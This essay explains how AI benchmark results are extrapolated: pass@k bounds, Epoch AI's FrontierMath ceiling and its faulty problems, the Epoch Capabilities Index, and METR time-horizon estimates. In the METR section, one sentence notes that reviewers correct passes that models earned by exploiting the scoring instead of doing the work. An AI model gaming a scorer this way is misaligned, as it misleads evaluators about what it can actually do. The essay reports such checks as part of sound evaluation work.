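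The uncertainty comes largely from problems that a model is likely to miss in 16 attempts but solve within 1,000. If the chance of success on each attempt is p = 0.005, a problem has a 92% chance of remaining unsolved after 16 attempts, so it usually looks the same as an impossible one. After 1,000 attempts, that chance is 0.7%. As a rule of thumb, the uncertainty comes from problems with p between 1/k and 1/n.

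The rule fails in some cases, including on GSM8K. All of the remaining failures there come from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, a rate well within the troublesome band. But the model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so 64 attempts separate the hard problem from the rest with almost no uncertainty. Singh and Singh also built artificial benchmarks that shared the same hard tasks and differed only in the easy ones. At 16 attempts, the width of the range changed by a factor of 28. The evaluator sees only the pooled counts, so how well the hard tasks stand out depends on the easy ones.

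The last column of the table, where 64 attempts seem to be enough to predict 1,000, assumes that the evaluator has unlimited problems and knows the counts exactly. Singh and Singh needed more than the usual 16 digits of computer arithmetic to calculate the ranges for 64 attempts, and nobody measures counts that precisely on 128 problems. For benchmarks of the actual size, they also calculated an interval guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time. For the 8B model on MATH with 16 attempts, this interval typically runs from practically zero to 42% of problems unsolved. It is deliberately crude because it uses only the number of problems with no successes, and a better method would narrow it.

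### What an assumed curve adds

A forecaster who assumes a curve gets a single number instead of a range. Singh and Singh tested the accuracy of that number for the Beta-Binomial model that Kazdan and colleagues recommend, fitting it to the counts from 64 attempts. They adjusted the true shares a little because a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts may still have a p slightly above zero. For CodeContests, where the model never solved 87 of the 140 problems, this adjustment alone lowers the unsolved share after 1,000 attempts from 71.3% to 67.8%.

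On MATH and CodeContests, the forecasts of the share of problems left unsolved were somewhat too high. For the 8B model on MATH, the forecast was 8.7% and the reference value was 6.6%. On GSM8K, the forecast was far too low, at 0.001% compared with a reference value of 0.21% (uncertainty interval 0.09% to 0.38%). A Beta distribution is a smooth curve, so one that fits 126 fairly easy problems gives almost no probability to a single very hard problem far from the rest.

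This error hardly matters when estimating how many school word problems the model can solve, because both figures round to 100%. It would matter a great deal if the tasks were attacks on a computer system and we wanted to know how many would still fail after 1,000 tries.

Singh and Singh still leave room for fitting curves. A curve deserves some trust if it predicts results from attempts that the forecaster held back, and Kazdan and colleagues ran comparisons that provide this kind of evidence, though not on GSM8K. Singh and Singh ask evaluators to report three things separately: the direct estimates for k up to n, the range that the data allow beyond n, and any forecast that depends on a chosen curve, along with its record on held-back data.

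They also offer a simple inequality that needs no curve and very little arithmetic. Let U(n) be the share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts. Then for any larger k,

U(n)^(k/n) ≤ U(k) ≤ U(n).

The right-hand side holds because more attempts can't make a solved task unsolved. The left-hand side holds because a model tends to solve the easy tasks first, so the tasks that remain are harder on average. If the first n attempts solve a certain share of all the tasks, the next n can be expected to solve at most the same share of the remainder. For example, if 16 attempts leave 40% unsolved, then 32 attempts must leave at least 40% of 40%, or 16%. The unsolved share reaches the lower limit when every task has the same p, and the upper limit when every task is either certain to be solved or impossible.

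### Where would GPT-5 have stopped?

FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. The answers are typically large integers or complicated exact expressions, so a model can't realistically guess them.

In October 2025, the best single-run score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath was 29%. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI tried to find out how much higher the models of the time could score with more tries. Epoch ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems and counted the problems it solved at least once.

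| Runs | Problems solved | Share solved | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

GPT-5's gains from doubling the number of runs clearly shrank, whereas earlier work had suggested that every doubling might add the same amount, in which case the model would eventually solve everything. On average, each gain was about one percentage point smaller than the one before, so Epoch expected half a point from the next doubling and nothing after that. Allowing for small gains to continue somewhat longer, it estimated that the share of problems solved would level off below 50%.

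Other readings of the table are possible. If each gain is 70% of the one before, which fits the last few rows about as well, the remaining gains total 3.5 points and the curve stops just short of 50%. If instead the gains stop shrinking and stay at 1.5 points, GPT-5 reaches 100% after about two trillion runs. Epoch notes that it can't rule out a function that grows very slowly and has no limit.

The inequality shows how much of the estimate comes from the data. After 32 runs, 53.8% of the problems were unsolved. Ignoring sampling error, pass@64 could therefore be anywhere from 46.2% to 71%, and pass@320 anywhere from 46.2% to nearly 100%.

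These upper limits are too high because they use only one row of the table. GPT-5 could reach them only if every problem had the same p of about 2%, and then it would have scored 2% on its first run instead of 29%. The same reasoning gives a tighter limit when applied to the last two rows. Between the 16th and the 32nd run, GPT-5 solved four of the 160 problems that were still open, or 2.5%. Since the remaining problems keep getting harder on average, each further batch of 16 runs should solve at most 2.5% of what is left. That limits pass@64 to about 49% and pass@320 to about 66%.

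Without any assumption about the shape of the curve, Epoch's figures support "below 50%" for twice as many runs, though the rate behind this is based on four problems and has considerable sampling error. The figures don't support "below 50%" for several hundred runs, and for unlimited runs they are consistent with any value from 46% to 100%.

### A hundred more tries at ten problems

Epoch also checked this more directly by randomly picking ten problems that GPT-5 had not solved and giving it another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them.

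As Epoch concluded, this result shows that GPT-5 would not solve many more problems with 100 more attempts. But the test could have missed a smaller number of solvable problems, and GPT-5 needed only 11 more to reach 50%. If a quarter of the problems in the pool had been solvable within the extra attempts, a random sample of ten would still have included none of them about 6% of the time.

The choice of pool matters more. Epoch drew the ten only from problems that no model, including GPT-5, had solved. This excluded 31 problems that some other model had solved and GPT-5 hadn't, where one would expect GPT-5 to have its best chances.

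A run of 132 failures is also consistent with a small but useful p. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, where the model gets each step right half of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand, so the model needs 709 tries for an even chance of solving the problem. It has an 88% chance of failing 132 times in a row. Epoch would still want to count such a problem as within reach, and by that standard its own check used too few attempts.

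### From one model to all of them

The headline figure of 70% refers to the models of October 2025 combined. Epoch pooled its 32 runs of GPT-5 with 95 others it already had, including 16 runs of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The 57% is an observed minimum for the group and involves no extrapolation.

The models mostly solved the same problems. The 32 runs of GPT-5 contributed only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, which Epoch attributes to its web search tool. No other model had one, and it helps with problems that depend on obscure results. If this is right, those 14 problems reflect the test conditions more than differences between the models, and GPT-5 with web search would have had a higher ceiling too.

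Epoch estimated the cap by adding to the 57% what further runs might bring. ChatGPT Agent had gone from 27% with one run to 49% with 16, and each doubling of runs also added about one point less than the one before. That left roughly 6 points for it to gain, while GPT-5 had about 1. Epoch assumed that these gains would not overlap, which brought the total to 64%. It had no comparable series for the other models, so it assumed another 6 points for all of them combined, the same as for ChatGPT Agent, and rounded the total to 70%.

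Epoch acknowledged that this was partly guesswork. Treating the gains as separate raises the cap, which is the cautious choice for a claim of "less than 70%". But the cap also relies on the earlier assumption that gains keep shrinking by a point per doubling, now for two models instead of one, and extends it to a mixed group of models for which nobody had measured any gains.

The remaining 30% included an allowance for mistakes in the benchmark. Epoch had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and raised this to 10% to be careful. It therefore estimated that models at the time could not solve 20% of the problems in FrontierMath.

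### Faulty problems

If a problem's answer key is wrong, a model that reasons correctly has zero probability of being marked correct. More attempts help only if the model happens to make an error that leads to the key's answer. From the scores alone, such a problem looks like one that is far too hard for the model.

When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, it found two problems on which correct answers had been marked wrong, as it explains in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. After Epoch fixed them, GPT-5.2 Pro and another version of GPT-5.2 got credit for both, and three other models, including the older GPT-5 Pro, got credit for one.

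Many more problems turned out to have errors than the 10% cautiously allowed for in the ceiling estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released version 2 in June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another 5. Together these are about 43% of the 300 problems in those tiers, ten of which are public.

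The estimated cap of 70% left 30% of the problems unsolved for any reason, but mistakes alone affected more than 30%. Either models could solve some of the faulty problems as marked, or the cap was too high even for the old answer key. Other faulty problems were probably among the 125 that no model had solved, which included the ten that GPT-5 failed 132 times each. If faults were as common among those 125 as in the rest of the benchmark, about four of the ten had one. The true number may well be higher, because a fault makes a problem less likely to count as solved. The extra 100 tries on those faulty problems may have tested only the answer key.

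Statistics on repeated attempts can't detect this. Singh and Singh define p as the chance that the whole procedure, including the marking, records a success. Under that definition, the 134 problems and the shrinking gains are good data about version 1, but poorer data about how much mathematics GPT-5 could do.

### What the later scores do and do not test

Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that all models scored higher on version 2 of FrontierMath, with a similar ranking, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. By September 2026, the best FrontierMath score had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

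The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's score on the revised Tier 4 as 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

None of this refutes the 70% cap, because Epoch stated it for the models of October 2025. A score of 94% in 2026 doesn't show whether GPT-5 would level off at 48% or climb to 80% after a million runs.

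Epoch pooled the runs on the reasoning that once some model has solved a problem, the next models will solve it reliably. Later results on Tier 4 offer a small test of this. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, some model had solved 13 of the tier's 48 problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 in a single run, but only 4 of the 35 that no model had solved. The pooled set was therefore a good guide to which problems the next model would solve, but a poor guide to where progress would stop. That run raised the pooled count to 17, and GPT-5.4's runs raised it to 20, as Epoch reported in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. By September, models had solved every problem on the corrected version.

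Such a step can happen when a problem looks out of reach because everyone, including its author, has overestimated how hard it is. GPT-5.4 solved one such problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed.

Scores may also be rising because models are familiar with the test, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of the problems and many of the solutions. The evidence suggests otherwise, at least for the earlier models. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and 18% of those that OpenAI had, while GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% and 25%. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them against 42% of the others. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences, on Tier 4 or on Tiers 1–3, was statistically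 significant.

Epoch had hoped later scores would show whether models were solving new problems or becoming more reliable on problems that some model had already solved. The corrections make this harder to tell on Tiers 1–3. If a model now solves a problem that no model solved in 2025, it may have a new ability, or the old answer key may have been wrong.

Properly testing the cap would require running GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and the other old models on version 2, with the tools they had in 2025 and many more attempts. The current limit of a million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) matches the limit GPT-5 had in its 32 runs, so at least that condition would stay the same. If the pooled share passed 70%, the cap would be wrong about what those models could do. A share that stayed below 70% after thousands of attempts per problem would support the cap much better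 than the 2025 evidence did, but wouldn't prove it for unlimited attempts.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* includes Epoch's announcement that it has added version 2 scores for some notable models, including recent Claude Opus models. Ordinary scores like these correct the start of a curve but don't show where it ends. A first step that requires no new attempts would be to re-mark the answers from the 127 old runs wherever Epoch changed only the answer key, not the question. Any problem newly counted as solved would raise the 57%.

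## How are easy and hard tests placed on one scale?

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI. Suppose another model takes only FrontierMath and scores 50%. It is better at mathematics than GPT-5 mini, even though 50% is lower than 78%. To follow progress from the easy test to the hard one, we need to know how much better it is and what it would have scored on the mock AIME.

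Saturated tests and tests on which every model scores zero don't help place easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI points out that models also improve so fast that they spend little time between these two extremes.

Schools solved a similar problem long ago, when they had to compare students who sat different exams. They used item response models, which estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI with the formula

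score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how much the tasks within a test differ in difficulty. It is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from solving almost none of them to almost all.

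Solving the formula for ability gives

α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score)).

For GPT-5 mini, the right-hand side is 1.27 on the mock AIME and −1.45 on FrontierMath. If both tests had a slope of 1, FrontierMath would be 2.7 units harder. A model that scored 50% on FrontierMath would be 2.7 units above the mock AIME's difficulty, so we would expect it to score 94% on the mock AIME.

### Fitting and anchoring the scale

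One shared model isn't enough in practice, because scores are noisy and nobody knows the slopes in advance. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer tests, since such a model does little to link the tests.

A program then estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

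The scores alone don't fix the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling those values and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

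Standard item response models use the result on each question, but Ho and colleagues used only each test's overall score because question-level results don't exist for many of the tests they wanted to include. They acknowledge that, as a side effect, splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the result.

### Why the hardest test is so difficult to place

The S-curve is nearly flat at its ends. The table shows the effect on a test of 50 equally hard tasks with a slope of 1.

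| Model's ability relative to the test | Expected score | Expected tasks solved | Chance of solving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 25 | practically 0 |
| 2 units below | 12% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 4 units below | 1.8% | 0.9 | 40% |
| 6 units below | 0.25% | 0.1 | 88% |
| 8 units below | 0.03% | 0.02 | 98% |

Near the middle of the curve, a difference of two units changes the expected number of solved tasks from 25 to 6, which is easy to detect. Lower down, the same difference changes it only from 0.9 to 0.1. If the best model solves nothing, we can barely tell from the data whether the test is 4 units above it or 8.

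The slope is uncertain too. A model that solves one task in 50 could be 3.9 units below the test's difficulty if the slope is 1, or about half that if the slope is 2. With the steeper slope, the model would need half as much progress to reach 50%.

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests somewhat. Few models do well on these tests, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, which makes the difficulty uncertain. The error probably goes upwards because a score that is low by chance raises the estimated difficulty more than a score that is high by chance lowers it. If a model that should solve one task happens to solve two, its estimated distance below the test shrinks from 3.9 units to 3.2. If it happens to solve none, only the penalty on extreme values and the scores of other models stop the estimated distance from growing without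 limit.

This error makes the hardest tests look further out of reach than they are. Ho and colleagues placed tests such as FrontierMath Tier 4 well above the best models of late 2025. Less than a year later, models had solved all of the corrected version of Tier 4, so a large estimated distance doesn't mean that a test will remain unsolved for long.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as inputs. The scores come from Epoch's own runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that it uses its own runs and the leaderboards partly to limit bias, since developers may publish only their best results.

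The index uses different anchors from the paper, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slopes with two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning tasks and has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35 more.

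The highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI got this figure by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release by June 2026. A separate line through ten non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year.

On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the 1.8% and 0.25% rows of the table differ by about 9.5 points, or eight months of progress at the yearly rate. On a test as shallow as WeirdML, they differ by 25 points, or almost two years. An evaluator who sees a score of zero on a new test could easily be wrong by that much about when models will solve it.

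Each model's score also has a 90% interval. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to five or six months of progress. Epoch fixed the scores of the two anchor models by definition, so they have no interval. For other models, the intervals tend to widen with distance from the anchors. The interval for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, ran from 86 to 103.

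Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, set by GPT-6 Astra. Using data from the start of September, Epoch had projected 168.0 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, so the record was at the top of the expected range. Epoch noted that the score was above the trend but called it just one data point.

The exact position doesn't support further conclusions, because Epoch had changed its statistical method in between. It now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a probability distribution for every ability, difficulty and slope. The change shifted the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. There is a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability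 that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

These probabilities and intervals assume that the statistical model behind them is right, including its assumption that a single number describes ability. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra an earlier overall score of 166, with 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Which AI model is ahead therefore depends on the mix of tests.

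### How well the method predicts

Ho and colleagues checked whether the formula could fill gaps in the data by repeatedly hiding a tenth of the scores, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. The predictions explained about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of around 10 percentage points. The formula is useful for estimating how a known model would do on a known test, but predicting results on a new test is much harder.

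Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities.

The estimated speed of progress hardly depended on which tests were used. Across the whole period from 2023, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. When the team dropped tests at random and refitted the statistical model 100 times, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on tests that developers report in their announcements than on other tests. This could be a sign of training for the test, but random splits often produced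 differences of that size.

To backtest the forecasts, the team extended the September 2024 trend forward, and the resulting forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They had deliberately chosen the worst starting point, just as reasoning models arrived, so the small error is fairly encouraging. It also shows the weakness of the method, since no one could have predicted the change from the earlier scores.

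The paper's forecast was 4.4 units by October 2028. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit is about 24 index points. By this rough conversion, the forecast line reaches about 161 in June 2026, close to Claude Fable 5's 162.5, and about 167 in November, well below the record of 174.

Ho and colleagues also tried to detect faster progress automatically. In simulated data where ability suddenly began to grow twice as fast, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If the chance of a real acceleration were one in five and the method never missed one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. The team recommends using the method to decide what to investigate, which seems right.

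On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold the team had set. The break came about five months before the first reasoning models, so they can't fully explain the speedup if the date is right.

### Does a point mean the same everywhere?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, and a change in the trend's slope should mean faster or slower progress. The objection is that ability has no natural unit, so these equal steps come from the formula and not from the models.

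On a test with a slope of 1, gaining one unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, a second unit raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. These gains count as equal steps only because the scale assumes an S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about as well. On that line, the third step is less than a third as large as the first. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one set of steps to the other. The choice may have little effect on the overall picture, because each model's ability is estimated from several tests, at different points on their curves.

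A larger change to the scale could change the shape of the trend. Suppose we count every index point below 135 as 2.3 points. The models stay in the same order, and if we redraw each test's curve to match, all the predicted scores stay the same. But the earlier trend now rises by 14 points a year, the same as the later one, so the acceleration disappears. If we instead use a scale that doubles with every 10 index points, the straight line since September 2024 becomes exponential growth, doubling about every nine months.

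The original index is simpler, since it uses the same S-curve for every test, while the stretched version needs curves with a bend in them. That simplicity is a good reason to use the original index, but a weaker reason to believe that models really began to improve twice as fast.

The tests have changed along with the models, which makes an acceleration harder to interpret. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards involve mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Adding them shifts the meaning of "general capability" towards those skills. The formula can adjust for tests that are harder or steeper, but not for a gradual change in what the tests measure.

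We can still check the order of the models and their predicted scores, because no stretching of the scale changes them. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value back into an expected score on each test. With the slope and difficulty given above, Claude Opus 5, at 161.6 on the index, should score about 97% on ARC-AGI. It scored 97.5%, though Epoch may have used that result in the fit. Predicting a score that Epoch hadn't yet seen would be a better test.

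Forecasts can be used to check the scale itself. Suppose the best model is at 140 on the index one year and 154 the next. A straight line on the index predicts 168 for the third year, while a straight line on the doubling scale predicts the equivalent of 161. On a test with a difficulty of 165 and ARC-AGI's slope, these forecasts correspond to scores of 65% and 30% respectively, and a year later we would know which was closer. For forecasting, the index only needs to be a scale on which past trends have been a good guide to later scores, even if it has no natural unit. Its record on that is decent but short.

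A model's test scores, even when predicted accurately, may not show how well it does other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Predicting scores on a test nobody has taken

The formula can't predict anything about a new test, because the test's difficulty and slope are unknown until some models have taken it. One way around this is to judge the difficulty from the tasks themselves, either by timing people as they do them or by rating what each task demands.

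Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of different kinds of knowledge and reasoning, and had a language model apply them. They used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. These predictions were better than those of systems trained directly on the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks held out of the training data.

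This gives an evaluator a difficulty estimate for a hard test even if every model scores zero on it. But the evaluator still has to estimate how ratings relate to success from questions that some models can answer. For questions rated much harder than those, the prediction again depends on the shape of the curve in a range with hardly any data.

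## How long a task can a model complete, and what happens when the tests run out of long tasks?

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it. It then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. The group introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and its chart of the results is now one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows the chart from GPT-3.5, which could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, to Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 12 hours in February 2026.

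Researchers measure a task's length by timing people, so a task that takes people 16 hours counts as a 16-hour task even if every model fails it. But someone has to spend those 16 hours, and nobody has done this for most of the longest tasks.

### From human times to a curve

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the 228 tasks used for the estimates below. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person a few seconds. Another 157, from a collection called HCAST, cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity and take people between about a minute and 30 hours. The last five, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that take people at least eight hours.

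According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher usually estimates its length.

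The model then makes several attempts at each task, usually six to eight, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for attempts that earned a pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct the scores where necessary. Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the S-curve from the item response model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, but the slope is now a property of the model instead of the test. A program finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that comes from a large family of similar ones.

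When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. For any other success rate p, solving it for t gives

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

so the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, that comes to about 1.2 hours. These are roughly the values for Opus 4.6. Someone who needs it to succeed four times out of five should give it tasks a tenth as long as someone who is content with half.

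Opus 4.6 has an unusually shallow curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length for the original tasks. Measured the same way, Opus 4.6's slope is only about 0.4. Doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8 for an average model and by 1.5 for Opus 4.6.

At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can differ widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, around GPT-5's horizon at the time, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retries would therefore help mainly with the last group, and with a handful of attempts at each task GPT-5 would solve roughly two thirds of them instead of half.

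A model with a two-hour horizon will solve some eight-hour tasks, so the horizon isn't the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way. The horizon also differs from the time the model spends working, because models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The missing long tasks

The estimates have become less certain as the models have approached the longest tasks. The table shows METR's 50% horizons with their confidence intervals. The first five rows date from January 2026. The last row is the figure Lee gives, which came after a March correction that lowered some recent estimates by up to a fifth.

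| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Upper end ÷ estimate | Estimate ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 | 1.9 |
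| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h | 5.5 | 2.4 |

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was almost as uncertain, because the older test set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and an upper limit of over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and brought the upper limit down to 12 hours. Three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, and the upper limit for that model was again very high.

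An invented example shows why the upper end of a horizon estimate becomes unreliable first. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, and we draw the curve through that point and its success rate on eight-hour tasks. If that rate is 55%, the curve reaches 50% at 11 hours, which is the model's horizon. At 60% the horizon is 19 hours, at 65% it is 43 hours, and at 70% it is about 210 hours, or more than five working weeks. With 31 long tasks, luck alone can easily move a success rate of 60% by nine points in either direction. A drop that size would cut the estimated horizon by a little over half, while an equal rise could multiply it several times.

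METR calculates its confidence intervals by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve each time. Some draws leave out many of the long tasks that the model failed. With so few failures left, the curve falls slowly and crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the data. Short tasks don't prevent this, because a model with a 12-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon would both pass nearly all of them.

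Opus 4.6 had few failures from which to estimate its limits. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, the test set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the new result at roughly 16 hours, the limit given in the notice. The result is better evidence that Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the tasks can measure than that its horizon was 16 hours rather than 30. Lee had similarly concluded that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could tell from the chart whether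 progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical accident.

### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

The curve's path beyond the longest test tasks depends on its slope, which depends partly on how a model does on tasks that last only minutes. In a March 2026 note, METR described the consequences, starting with a mistake it had made itself.

Until early March, METR's fitting program included a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. If the data fix a strong model's success rate at 75% on two-hour tasks, the curve drops to 50% at 9.6 hours with a slope of 0.7, and at 12.5 hours with a slope of 0.6. A flatter curve therefore raises the estimate of how long a task a strong model can complete, and lowers it for a weak model that solves only 25% of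 two-hour tasks.

Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The first estimate for Opus 4.6, as reported by the newsletter Natural 20, was 14.5 hours, with an interval reaching 98 hours. The corrected estimate was 12 hours, with an interval reaching 66 hours.

In the note, METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This hypothetical model is at least as good as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

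The S-curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Its penalty is logarithmic, so a failure that the curve gave a one-in-a-thousand chance is penalized three times as much as one it gave a one-in-ten chance. Fitting the easy failures therefore makes the whole curve shallower, including the part beyond the long tasks, where few data points constrain it. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

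A few mistakes on ten-minute tasks can add hours to the estimated limit. METR saw a substantial drop of this kind only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the task set.

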